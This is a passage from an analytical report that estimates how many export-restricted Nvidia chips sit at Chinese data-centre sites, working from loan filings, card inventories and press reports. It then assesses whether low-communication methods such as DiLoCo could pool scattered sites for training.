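Reuters found no proof in the filings that these servers held chips barred from export to China. But the entry for the 1,024-chip deal gives a computing power of "989 PFLOPs", which narrows the choice of chip. At the H100's peak speed, the total would be:

**1,024 × 989 teraFLOP per second = 1,013 petaFLOP per second**

The listed figure is 2% lower, perhaps because somebody multiplied by 1,000 instead of 1,024. By the same calculation, 1,024 H20s would deliver only about 150 petaFLOP per second and 1,024 A100s about 320, so neither chip matches the listed figure.

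The H800 and H200 do fit, because they have the same peak speed as the H100. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. A company that already owns servers can sell them to a leasing firm and rent them back, so a lease signed in 2024 could cover H800s that arrived lawfully the year before. H100s or H200s in China in 2024 would almost certainly have been smuggled.

Aperia Cloud Services, part of the Singapore group whose executives face fraud charges, bought Dell servers with H800s that later appeared in the filings of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, doesn't give the number of servers and says it was unclear how Longteng obtained them. A buyer who planned to use the servers in Singapore could have bought the H100, which has faster chip-to-chip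 connections, so the servers seem to have been meant for China from the start, though Aperia may have bought them while such sales were lawful.

The declared prices are weak evidence the other way. The servers in the 1,024-chip deal were valued at up to $450,000 each, or about $56,000 per chip. Another 128 servers, financed by an arm of the state-backed aviation group AVIC, were worth $57 million, or $445,000 each. Chinese buyers of smuggled H100s were paying around $50,000 per chip in 2024, while the Supermicro case implies about $31,000. But H800s also became scarce once Nvidia had to stop selling them, and borrowers benefit from high valuations, so price alone can't show which chips these were.

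### Estimating the cluster from its network cards

A separate inventory at the Shanghai centre listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards and 730 BlueField-3 units, both of which are network cards that go inside servers. The number of cards gives a second way to estimate the number of chips, and is also evidence about whether the chips could train one model together.

ConnectX-7 cards carry up to 400 gigabits per second. In a server built for large training runs, each AI chip normally has its own card, which it uses to exchange gradients with chips in other servers. BlueField-3 units usually connect the server to storage and outside networks, so a server needs only one or two.

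Nvidia's published designs broadly support these ratios but differ in detail. The DGX H100, Nvidia's own eight-chip server, has eight ConnectX-7 cards for its chips, two more for storage and management, and no BlueField-3 as standard. The later DGX B200 has eight ConnectX-7 cards and two BlueField-3 units. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro offer other combinations.

| Cards in the inventory | Cards per server | Servers | Chips |
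|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ConnectX-7 | 8 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 ConnectX-7 | 10 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 730 BlueField-3 | 1 | 730 | 5,840 |
| 730 BlueField-3 | 2 | 365 | 2,920 |

The figures in the last two columns are inferred, because the inventory lists cards, not chips. The estimates differ by more than a factor of three, but they don't have to conflict, because the site could contain two types of server. If 365 servers followed the DGX B200 pattern, with two BlueField-3 units and eight ConnectX-7 cards each, they would use all 730 BlueField-3 units and 2,920 of the ConnectX-7 cards. The other 7,080 ConnectX-7 cards would fill 708 servers of the DGX H100 type. The site would then have 1,073 servers and about 8,600 chips, consistent with both card counts.

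For the true number to be near 3,000, about 7,000 ConnectX-7 cards would have to be somewhere other than in servers with AI chips. Some certainly could be, since storage servers use the same cards, operators keep spares, and a company that rents out servers might buy cards for machines it has not received. The 512 leased servers, with eight to ten cards each, would need between 4,096 and 5,120 cards, only about half of the inventory.

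A reasonable reading is that Century Litong and its neighbours had, or were preparing for, between 3,000 and 10,000 chips. With 10,000 chips, the site would be on the boundary between the middle and top bands and could match GPT-4's training compute in about two months.

That conversion assumes each chip is as fast as an H100. If many of the cards connected H20s, which were legal in 2024 and use the same kind of network, 10,000 chips would have only as much computing power as about 1,500 H100s. The card counts also don't show whether any of the chips were smuggled.

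The fast network cards make it less likely that the centre is just a warehouse of unconnected servers. Buying roughly one per chip makes most sense for a colocated cluster. A company that only wants to serve finished models to customers can manage with far fewer, because each server can work alone. This evidence is only suggestive, since some buyers get the cards as part of the standard server configuration.

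### The Blackwell rack

Filings about Blackwell chips are stronger evidence of a breach because those chips have always been off limits. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack at the centre to secure a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed such racks were too big to smuggle.

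A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that Kezhan also listed 32 H200 servers. These have attracted less attention than the GB200 server but contain more chips, 256 if each has eight. The United States had not yet begun to license H200s for China, so if Kezhan's description is accurate, somebody almost certainly smuggled them.

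The size of Kezhan's loan is consistent with its list of servers. The loan was 90 million yuan, or about $13 million. Excluding the GB200 server, that is roughly $410,000 for each H200 server, close to the average value in Century Litong's leases. Shuoyao's loan is harder to explain, because at $50,000 per chip the GB300 rack would be worth $3.6 million, about a quarter of what the bank lent. Either the bank accepted a very high valuation or the loan had other security, which might include more servers.

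Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, with the required export licence, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Gigabyte has not published the licence or explained how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

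A licence to send a rack to Malaysia wouldn't allow anyone to send it on to China. By late 2025 Malaysia also required a permit to re-export such chips. If Gigabyte's dates are right, whoever moved the rack would have needed permission from two governments.

None of this shows that Megaspeed supplied the site. According to Voltgrid News, Bloomberg has said it has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment there, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", Stan reports.

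At the centre, the chips that most clearly breached US controls total roughly 440 H100-equivalents, plus whatever is in the GB200 server. The 256 H200s count as 256 and the GB300 rack as about 180. These chips alone would put the site in the smallest band. The case for a larger cluster rests on Century Litong's servers, whose legal status is unknown.

At least three companies have equipment in the complex, and they may not share a network. Century Litong rents its servers out, so several customers could be using them at once for unrelated work. But an operator with 1,024 or more chips on one fast network could also rent the whole cluster to a single customer for a three-month run, which a university with four chips could not do.

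### Inner Mongolia, Anhui and Sharetronic

Other sites are connected with the same group of companies as the Shanghai centre. Nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips ended up at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province, according to a *New York Times* investigation carried by *The Straits Times* as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Alice Huang is Megaspeed's former chief executive.

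At eight chips per server, 400 servers hold 3,200 chips. An equal split among three companies would give each about 1,070, putting all three sites almost exactly at the boundary between the smallest and middle bands. An unequal split would put at least one site below that boundary. The Shanghai servers may also be among those that Reuters and Bloomberg had already found, so adding the three reports together could count some machines twice.

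Companies in the same network developed a large data centre in Wuhu, Anhui. One of them, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged 252 "AI computing modules" to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan in April 2026, but the documents did not give the modules' location. The loan works out to about $278,000 per module, which is too much for a single chip but about right for a board or server with eight. The modules therefore probably contained around 2,000 chips in total. If they were all in Wuhu and networked together, the site would be in the middle band. China Money Network cautions that the values in such filings don't necessarily represent new or separate purchases.

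A larger single purchase is associated with Sharetronic Data Technology, an electronics company listed in Shenzhen that also rents out computing power. Press reports connected it with 308 servers containing restricted Nvidia chips:

**308 servers × 8 chips = 2,464 chips**

In 90 days, that many H100s in one hall could do more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. But the figure is a total for the company, and Sharetronic could divide the servers among three or more data centres, with fewer than 1,000 chips in each.

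Each of these cases involves between 2,000 and about 4,000 chips, spread over an unknown number of buildings. That is far more than the four or eight chips that Chinese universities bought through public tenders, and far fewer than the roughly 16,000 that prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants diverted in a few weeks. Most of the buyers are companies that own or rent out data centres, as one would expect if smuggling were a wholesale trade, but on a smaller scale than the biggest American allegations suggest.

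The known sites resemble each other partly because of how reporters searched for them. They looked for companies connected with Huang and Megaspeed, and for equipment used as collateral for loans. Other buyers, or buyers who didn't need to borrow, could have much larger or much smaller sites.

### The plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai

The largest figure for any site in China comes from plans. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in the north-west of the country. The reporters worked from investment approvals, tenders and company filings. About 70% of the chips were to go to a single site:

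**115,000 × 0.7 = about 80,500 chips**

A hall with 80,500 H100s could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, well above what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. It would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, which a region with many wind and solar farms could reasonably supply. The other sites would share the remaining 34,500 chips, averaging about 1,000 each. If anyone had carried out the plans, the result would have looked much like the concentrated distribution, with most of the computing power at one site and the rest spread across many small ones.

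US officials doubted that the chips existed. They estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total, less than a third of what the one large site would have needed. That estimate now looks much too low. The servers that prosecutors say went to China through the Supermicro scheme in the spring of 2025 held about 16,300 chips, two thirds of the officials' figure for the whole country. Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is 466,000.

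The large site would have needed about one in six of the smuggled chips in China, by Epoch AI's figure. That is possible, but a developer would have had to outbid many other buyers. The plans are also weak evidence of what the developers had obtained. A company that wants land, cheap power and local approval has good reason to name the best-known chip in its application, whether or not it has a supplier.

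There is little public evidence of what was built. Construction had started in the area by the time of Bloomberg's report, but a finished building shows only that somebody has space and power for servers, which could contain Chinese chips. The Chinese government has since told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. According to the same report, the directive had halted one project in a north-western province that was going to use Nvidia chips.

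The Xinjiang site therefore does not belong in any band at present. The plans are good evidence that Chinese companies wanted a cluster far above 10,000 chips and thought local officials would not find the request absurd, but nobody has shown that such a cluster exists.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's own publications describe one large cluster in detail, the 2,048 H800s on which the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in under two months. DeepSeek says it bought its H800s while it was legal to do so, and Nvidia has supported this. The cluster falls in the middle band, and DeepSeek has already used it to do what the scattered-site view treats as difficult, but no one has shown that any of its chips were smuggled.

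The allegations about banned chips came later. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. In December the tech publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate the report and called the kind of smuggling described "far-fetched".

The most specific official statement about a location came in February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably clustered at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how many chips there were, how DeepSeek had obtained them, or how the US government knew this.

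If the official was right, this is the clearest case of a developer using smuggled chips for a large training run in one place. The word "clustered" matters more than the missing number, because no customs record or indictment describes how the chips were arranged after they arrived. But the account comes from a single anonymous official, and the US government had an interest in suggesting that Chinese success depended on American hardware.

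DeepSeek would be unlikely to train a successor to V3 on a cluster with less hardware than the 2,048 H800s it used for V3. To match their arithmetic speed, it would need about 820 Blackwell chips, which would fit in 103 eight-chip servers. A cluster of 4,000 Blackwell chips would reach the top band. The cluster most likely falls in the middle band, and the top band is a serious possibility, but this is inferred from what DeepSeek needed rather than from any count of chips.

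Nothing public links DeepSeek's reported site to the Inner Mongolian company in the *New York Times* investigation. A shared location would be weak evidence of a link, because Inner Mongolia is one of China's main regions for data centres.

### Placing the sites in bands

The table sorts the sites by size. The third column separates evidence that chips are present from evidence that somebody smuggled them, because several sites have only one of the two.

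| Site or owner | Chips | Installed, and smuggled? | Band | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai centre | 1,024 in one deal; perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 in all | Listed at the site; clear breaches only for the H200s and Blackwells | 1,000 to 10,000 | Fairly high for size, low for smuggling |
| Companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui | About 3,200 among them | At the companies; restricted models | Either side of 1,000 each | Low |
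| Wuhu Century Longteng | Perhaps 2,000 | Location and legal status unknown | 1,000 to 10,000 if together | Low |
| Sharetronic | About 2,460 | Count by company; restricted models | 1,000 to 10,000 if together | Low |
| Largest Xinjiang site | About 80,500 | Planned only | None yet | High that no such cluster has been shown |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | Unknown | Installed and smuggled, according to one US official | 1,000 to 10,000, or above | Low to moderate |

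The evidence best fits several clusters of a few thousand smuggled chips each. Each cluster could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary methods, but not one that would lead the field in 2026. No site in the table has a documented cluster of more than 10,000 smuggled chips, and none of the owners is a laboratory with only a few servers.

### Nvidia's argument about support

Nvidia's objection that data centres built from smuggled products can't work without its support is reasonable in principle. Engineers constantly have to replace failed chips in large clusters, and they may need the manufacturer's help with network faults.

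Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the figures for a rough test. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. Together they affected the equivalent of 1.3% of the chips. At the same rate:

**4,096 chips: about 55 failures in 54 days, or one a day**

**1,024 chips: about 14 failures in 54 days, or two a week**

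When a failure stops the run, engineers can restart it from the last saved copy of the model, and Meta still spent more than 90% of the time training. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, which is far too pessimistic, the owner would have lost about 9% of the chips in a year. Buyers who paid $50,000 for H100s that cost about $31,000 through normal channels had already accepted a 60% premium, so an extra 9% a year for spares would probably not have deterred them.

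Chinese engineers can also repair many of the chips. In July 2025 Reuters reported on a small industry in Shenzhen that fixes Nvidia's AI chips, including models the company could not lawfully sell in China. One workshop was repairing up to 500 a month. If chips failed at Meta's rate and every fault were repairable, that workshop could keep up with failures among about 66,000 chips. This partly answers ChinaTalk's doubts about repairs, at least for the older chips.

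The lack of support doesn't clearly favour small sites either. A large cluster has more failures, but its owner can employ technicians and keep ten spare servers for every 500 in use. A university with one server has no replacement when it breaks, so if the lack of support discourages any buyers, it may well be the small ones.

The known sites are only a partial test of how well a cluster runs without Nvidia's support. Century Litong is an official Nvidia partner, and if its servers contain lawfully bought H800s, it may have had normal support for them. The reported DeepSeek cluster would be a much better test, because it would have trained a major model on chips that Nvidia refuses to service. However, the only evidence for that cluster is a single official's statement. DeepSeek's engineers are also unusually good at getting the most out of Nvidia hardware, so a less experienced owner might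 do worse.

Nvidia's argument is strongest for machines like the GB300 rack in Shanghai. Its 72 chips depend on shared liquid cooling and thousands of internal connections, so a fault can affect much more than one server, and fewer outside workshops are likely to know how to repair the rack. Yet a Chinese bank apparently accepted the rack as security for a loan, which suggests the bank didn't expect a breakdown to make it useless.

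## What linking several sites would add

The best-documented sites in China, such as the data centre in Shanghai, probably hold between 1,000 and 10,000 chips each, and many universities have only a server or two. Linking sites could make the chips at both more useful for training. The benefit depends on how much worse the resulting model is when the sites rarely exchange data.

### How separate sites train one model

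DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site run many training steps on its own instead of combining gradients with the other sites after every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) describes how a round of DiLoCo works.

Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains its copy in the usual way for a fixed number of steps, often 30 and sometimes several hundred. The copies drift apart because they are learning from different text. Each site then works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round, and the sites average these changes:

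**shared change = (change at site 1 + change at site 2 + … + change at site n) ÷ n**

The sites apply the shared change to the model they all started from. This step usually includes momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds. Every site then replaces its copy with the result, and the next round begins.

According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors trained with as many as 500 steps between exchanges and lost only a little quality. At that interval, DeepSeek-V3's training run would need about 470 exchanges. Over a 10-gigabit line, each would take 72 minutes, for a total of 23 days, compared with 32 years if the sites exchanged data at every step.

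Compression reduces the traffic further. Sending each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one shortens the exchange from 72 minutes to nine, and the total from 23 days to three. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit numbers raised a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.09%, while 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%.

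Another approach is to send only the largest changes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, sent one change in 64, using 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

**(64 × 32 bits) ÷ (2 + 12 bits) = about 146 times less data**

Each participant recorded what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes. This probably explains why 2-bit values worked there but not in Google's test.

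Sites can also keep training while data is in transit. A version called Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time. In Google's 2026 experiments, each site sent one of 24 fragments at every step and received the updated fragment about two steps later, so the chips rarely had to wait.

Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth between sites would be needed to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size while keeping the chips computing at least half of the time. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 4.3 when the sites exchanged data every 100 steps, and 1.7 when they exchanged it every 300.

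Every site must still have enough memory for a complete copy of the model, so a laboratory with a single server can't join a training run for a very large one. The start-up Pluralis Research has trained a model that was split between participants, but it had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, came from the largest training run of its kind as of March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that each participant needed at least eight B200s. No more than 20 participants contributed to any round, and the average was 16.9. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates to the model, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% when Prime Intellect trained an earlier model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 112 H100s.

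Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion (80.6% against 84.3%). But Meta's model dates from 2023, so better training data may account for some of Covenant-72B's performance. The comparison is good evidence that separate training works at this size, but we can't tell from it exactly how much the separation reduced quality.

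The run was small compared with ordinary training runs. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its training took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 1/140 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and 1/210 of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. A single room with 155 H100s could have done as much computation in 90 days.

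This gap exists mostly because the method's users have been volunteers and small companies. Developers with large clusters have had little reason to train over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training by one organisation with several sites from training by a community of contributors with no central coordinator. Epoch AI doubted in December 2025 that community projects could gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, even though their runs had been growing about 20-fold a year. A company that already owned 20,000 smuggled chips would not need to gather them from contributors.

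Google's experiments are closer to that company's situation and include proper comparisons with ordinary training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips, and the results matched ordinary training at every size. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on tests of text, against 70.1% with ordinary training. With 16 groups and a smaller model, the text score held up, but the average on image tests fell from 37.6% to 33.6%.

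Google also mixed two generations of its own chips, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest, and added further variation in speed. The resulting model still matched one trained with every group waiting for the others. This matters because smuggled holdings may include A100s, H100s and B200s. A B200 is about eight times as fast as an A100, a much bigger difference than in Google's test, but an owner could compensate by putting more chips in the groups that use slower ones.

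In a separate test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

All of these models are much smaller than anything a developer would want to train on 20,000 chips. The trillion-token run used about 3 × 10²² operations, a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total. The methods work, but nobody has published a test with eight sites of several thousand chips each, which is the case that matters most for the known Chinese sites.

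### What each extra site costs

DiLoCo usually gets less out of each chip as the number of sites grows. One reason is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) explains a second reason, which applies even on the first step. Most training software rescales each gradient before applying it, and averaging after the rescaling gives a different result from averaging before it.

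Suppose training on one site's text would raise a parameter by 1.0, while training on another's would lower it by 0.1. Ordinary training averages the two changes, raising the parameter by 0.45. If each site first rescales its change to a standard size, the changes become +1 and −1 and cancel out.

Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for n sites is:

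**penalty = 1.5^(log₈ n)**

The exponent is 1 for eight sites, 2 for 64 and 3 for 512, so doubling the number of sites increases the penalty by about 14%. At 10,000 sites the penalty reaches 6, the figure Epoch AI gives.

Dividing by this penalty shows how much larger a training run an owner could carry out by linking all the sites than by using the largest one alone:

**gain from pooling = (total chips ÷ chips at the largest site) ÷ penalty**

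### Three ways to hold 20,000 chips

The table applies the formula to three invented holdings, each with 20,000 H100s. The last column gives the number of chips at a single site that could do an equally good run in the same time.

| Holding | Total ÷ largest site | Penalty | Gain from pooling | Equivalent chips in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sites of 200 | 100 | 2.45 | 41 | 8,150 |
| 8 sites of 2,500 | 8 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 13,300 |
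| 1 site of 15,000 and 25 of 200 | 1.33 | 1.89 | 0.7 | 10,600 |

Pooling makes the greatest difference to the hundred small sites. One site alone would need more than eight years to match GPT-4's training compute. All hundred linked together could match it in about 75 days, even though the penalty wastes well over half of their combined computing power.

The eight sites of 2,500 chips are the closest of the three to what reporters have found in China. Their owner could train a large model without pooling, since any one site could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in less than 40 days. Pooling would still be useful, because a single site would need about 15 months to match Llama 3.1-405B, while all eight together would need less than three months. It would also take the owner past the 10,000-chip line into the top band.

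For the owner of the 15,000-chip hall, linking all the sites would slow training. Adding the 25 small sites would increase the number of chips by a third but, according to the formula, almost double the compute needed for the same result. The owner would do better to train in the large hall alone and use the small sites for other work.

If each owner makes the best choice, the three holdings could support runs of similar size. In 90 days, the hundred small sites could do the equivalent of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the eight middle-sized sites 4.1 × 10²⁵, and the large hall alone 4.6 × 10²⁵. These totals differ by less than a factor of two, while the largest possible runs without pooling would differ by a factor of 75. If the formula is roughly right, how smuggled chips are divided between sites matters much less when one owner can link them all.

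In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations that training spread across many sites could exceed the training-compute thresholds in existing and proposed regulations, though the cost would rise rapidly for the largest runs.

The hundred small sites would need either one owner or a hundred owners willing to cooperate. Covenant-72B's developers needed a payment system and a validator that scored contributions and chose which to include. The calculation doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a hundred Chinese laboratories and start-ups to give up their chips for three months. If one company owned all the sites, it could avoid the penalty from linking them by moving the servers into one building.

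### When pooling pays

The gain is greater than 1 only if:

**total chips ÷ chips at the largest site > penalty**

Linking sites of equal size always passes this test under the formula, because the number of chips grows faster than the penalty, but linking a large hall to much smaller sites often fails it. With 26 sites the penalty is 1.89, so the owner of the 15,000-chip hall would need a total of about 28,300 chips to break even, which means about 530 chips at each of the 25 small sites instead of 200.

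An owner doesn't have to link every site, though. Adding one site to the hall brings a penalty of only 1.14, so a second site is worth linking if it has more than about 2,200 chips. An owner who has already linked the eight sites of 2,500 chips would gain from a ninth if it had more than about 470. Linking only a few large sites is usually better than also linking many small ones.

### How far to trust the formula

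The factor of 1.5 for eight sites depends on the size of the model. Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters in the ordinary way and with up to eight DiLoCo copies. In their results for ordinary training, loss falls in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.0953. They gave each model 20 tokens per parameter, so training compute grows with the square of model size. Together, these relationships turn a difference in loss into a difference in compute:

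**penalty = (loss with eight copies ÷ loss with ordinary training)²¹**

Because the exponent is so large, making up for a 1% higher loss takes 1.23 times as much compute. The table applies this to four of the model sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, eight copies | Penalty in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.621 | 2.2 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 3.019 | 1.6 |
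| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.698 | 1.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.351 | 1.25 |

The penalty falls steadily as models grow, and Google's success with eight groups at 9 billion parameters suggests that it keeps falling. Charles and colleagues also trained a 10-billion-parameter model with four copies and got a loss 0.3% above ordinary training. That is a penalty of about 1.06, while the formula gives 1.31 for four sites. The formula may overstate the penalty for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters trained across a small number of sites.

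The comparison slightly favours DiLoCo, because a single site can also use DiLoCo's averaging step without partners. Charles and colleagues found that doing so improved on ordinary training at every model size. Compared with a single site that uses this step, the penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters is about 1.35 instead of 1.25.

Not all results at eight sites have been good. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers. It ended with a higher loss than the same model trained the ordinary way and did worse on later tests. This roughly matches the table's prediction for a model of that size, so it's weak evidence against the method for much larger models.

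The biggest uncertainty is what happens beyond eight sites, because Epoch AI extrapolated from eight to 10,000. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 copies of a 178-million-parameter model. With DiLoCo's plain averaging, quality fell as the number of copies grew. A better method of combining the copies' changes substantially narrowed the gap with ordinary training, especially when there were many copies. The penalty at a hundred sites therefore depends partly on how the sites combine their changes, which the formula leaves out.

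That experiment was a hard test, because the copies split a batch of about 524,000 tokens. At 128 copies, each learned from about 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens, so a hundred sites would get 630,000 each, more than the entire batch in the experiment. Belilovsky and colleagues, who tested between 8 and 96 copies, found that the gap narrowed as they increased model size and the amount of data. They also found that a better optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the model, reduced the damage.

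The next table shows how many chips in one place each of the three holdings would be equivalent to under different starting penalties. The penalties are 1.25 and 2.2, the lowest and highest values for eight copies in the table above, and Epoch AI's 1.5.

| Penalty at eight sites | 100 sites of 200 | 8 sites of 2,500 | 1 site of 15,000 and 25 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12,200 | 16,000 | 14,100 |
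| 1.5 | 8,150 | 13,300 | 10,600 |
| 2.2 | 3,500 | 9,100 | 5,800 |

Even with the highest penalty, the hundred small sites gain a factor of 17 from pooling. But in every case, the large hall is worse off if it links all its satellites.

The result for the large hall is less certain than it looks, because the formula gives a site of 200 chips the same weight as one of 15,000. Google's system gives more weight to groups that process more text, so a small site would have little effect on the average and could do little harm. One could allow for this by weighting sites by their share of the chips. By the measure economists use for market concentration, this holding is equivalent to about 1.8 equal sites. The penalty would then be 1.12, and pooling would bring a 19% gain instead of a 30% loss. Nobody has tested pooling across sites of such unequal size, but the small sites add little on either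 calculation.

The time between exchanges also matters. The results behind the formula come from runs with an exchange every 30 steps, and slow connections might require much longer gaps. Charles and colleagues found that long gaps hurt larger models less. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges had little effect on a model of 160 million parameters but made models of 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. The smallest model used different training data, so size may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that large models can go hundreds of steps between exchanges without getting worse.

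### Large sites can use fibre instead

Owners of large halls may not need low-communication training. Separate halls connected by enough fibre-optic cable can exchange full gradients at every step, which removes the penalty. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models that developers trained across several data centres. Nvidia has tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

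Epoch AI estimates that a very fast link in the United States costs about $60,000 per kilometre, mostly for laying the cable. A 100-kilometre link would cost $6 million, plus a smaller amount for switches. Two halls of 2,500 H100s each would contain about $156 million worth of chips at $31,250 per chip, so the link would add about 4% to the cost of the chips. For a site with 200 chips, worth $6.25 million, the cable would cost almost as much as the chips. Renting existing cable could be cheaper in both cases.

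Low-communication training is therefore most valuable for sites that are small, far apart or both. It would matter more if smugglers mainly supply small laboratories, because DiLoCo and its successors are almost the only way to combine those laboratories' chips without moving them. Owners of halls with several thousand chips have another way to link the halls.

### Reinforcement learning and data generation

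The penalty applies to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips much better. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

Only the adjustment requires chips to combine gradients. The attempts are independent, so separate sites can make them without exchanging anything. Each site needs a recent copy of the model, though not necessarily the latest. Epoch AI notes that developers often use copies two to five updates old, which lets a site keep working while the next version is being sent.

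The amount of data is manageable. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, and a site with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in an hour and a half. It could send back a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or about 40 gigabytes, in around five minutes. One server with eight H200s has enough memory to run the model, so even very small sites could contribute.

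Prime Intellect tried this with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines took part, and the ones making attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They say the cause could be the separation or more general problems with reinforcement learning.

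Generating training data is easier still. A developer can have a finished model write worked solutions or practice conversations and use them later to train another model. Each site can generate text without communicating with the others and only has to send back the results.

The owner with one hall of 15,000 chips and 25 small sites could use all 20,000 chips for reinforcement learning and get the full benefit of the extra 5,000, with no penalty from averaging. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of four to one, 16,000 chips would make attempts and 4,000 would adjust the model. The 5,000 chips at the small sites could all make attempts, while the hall did everything else.

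An owner with only the hundred small sites would gain less. At the same ratio, a site that used its 200 chips to adjust the model could keep only 800 others busy, or four more sites. To use all hundred sites on one model, the owner would have to adjust it on about 20 of them, linked by low-communication training. The ratio isn't fixed, and tasks that need longer attempts would keep more of the scattered chips busy.

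Even five small sites could do useful work, however, because their operators could start from a model another company had published instead of pretraining their own. Prime Intellect did this when it built INTELLECT-2 on Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

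## What developers short of chips have done instead

If the main problem for Chinese developers were having their chips spread across too many sites, some of them should by now be training large models across sites. The lack of published work on pooling is weak evidence that they aren't, because a company using smuggled chips would be unlikely to publish its methods. But developers short of chips have done several other things fairly openly, which show what they thought was worth paying for.

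### Moving the servers into one building

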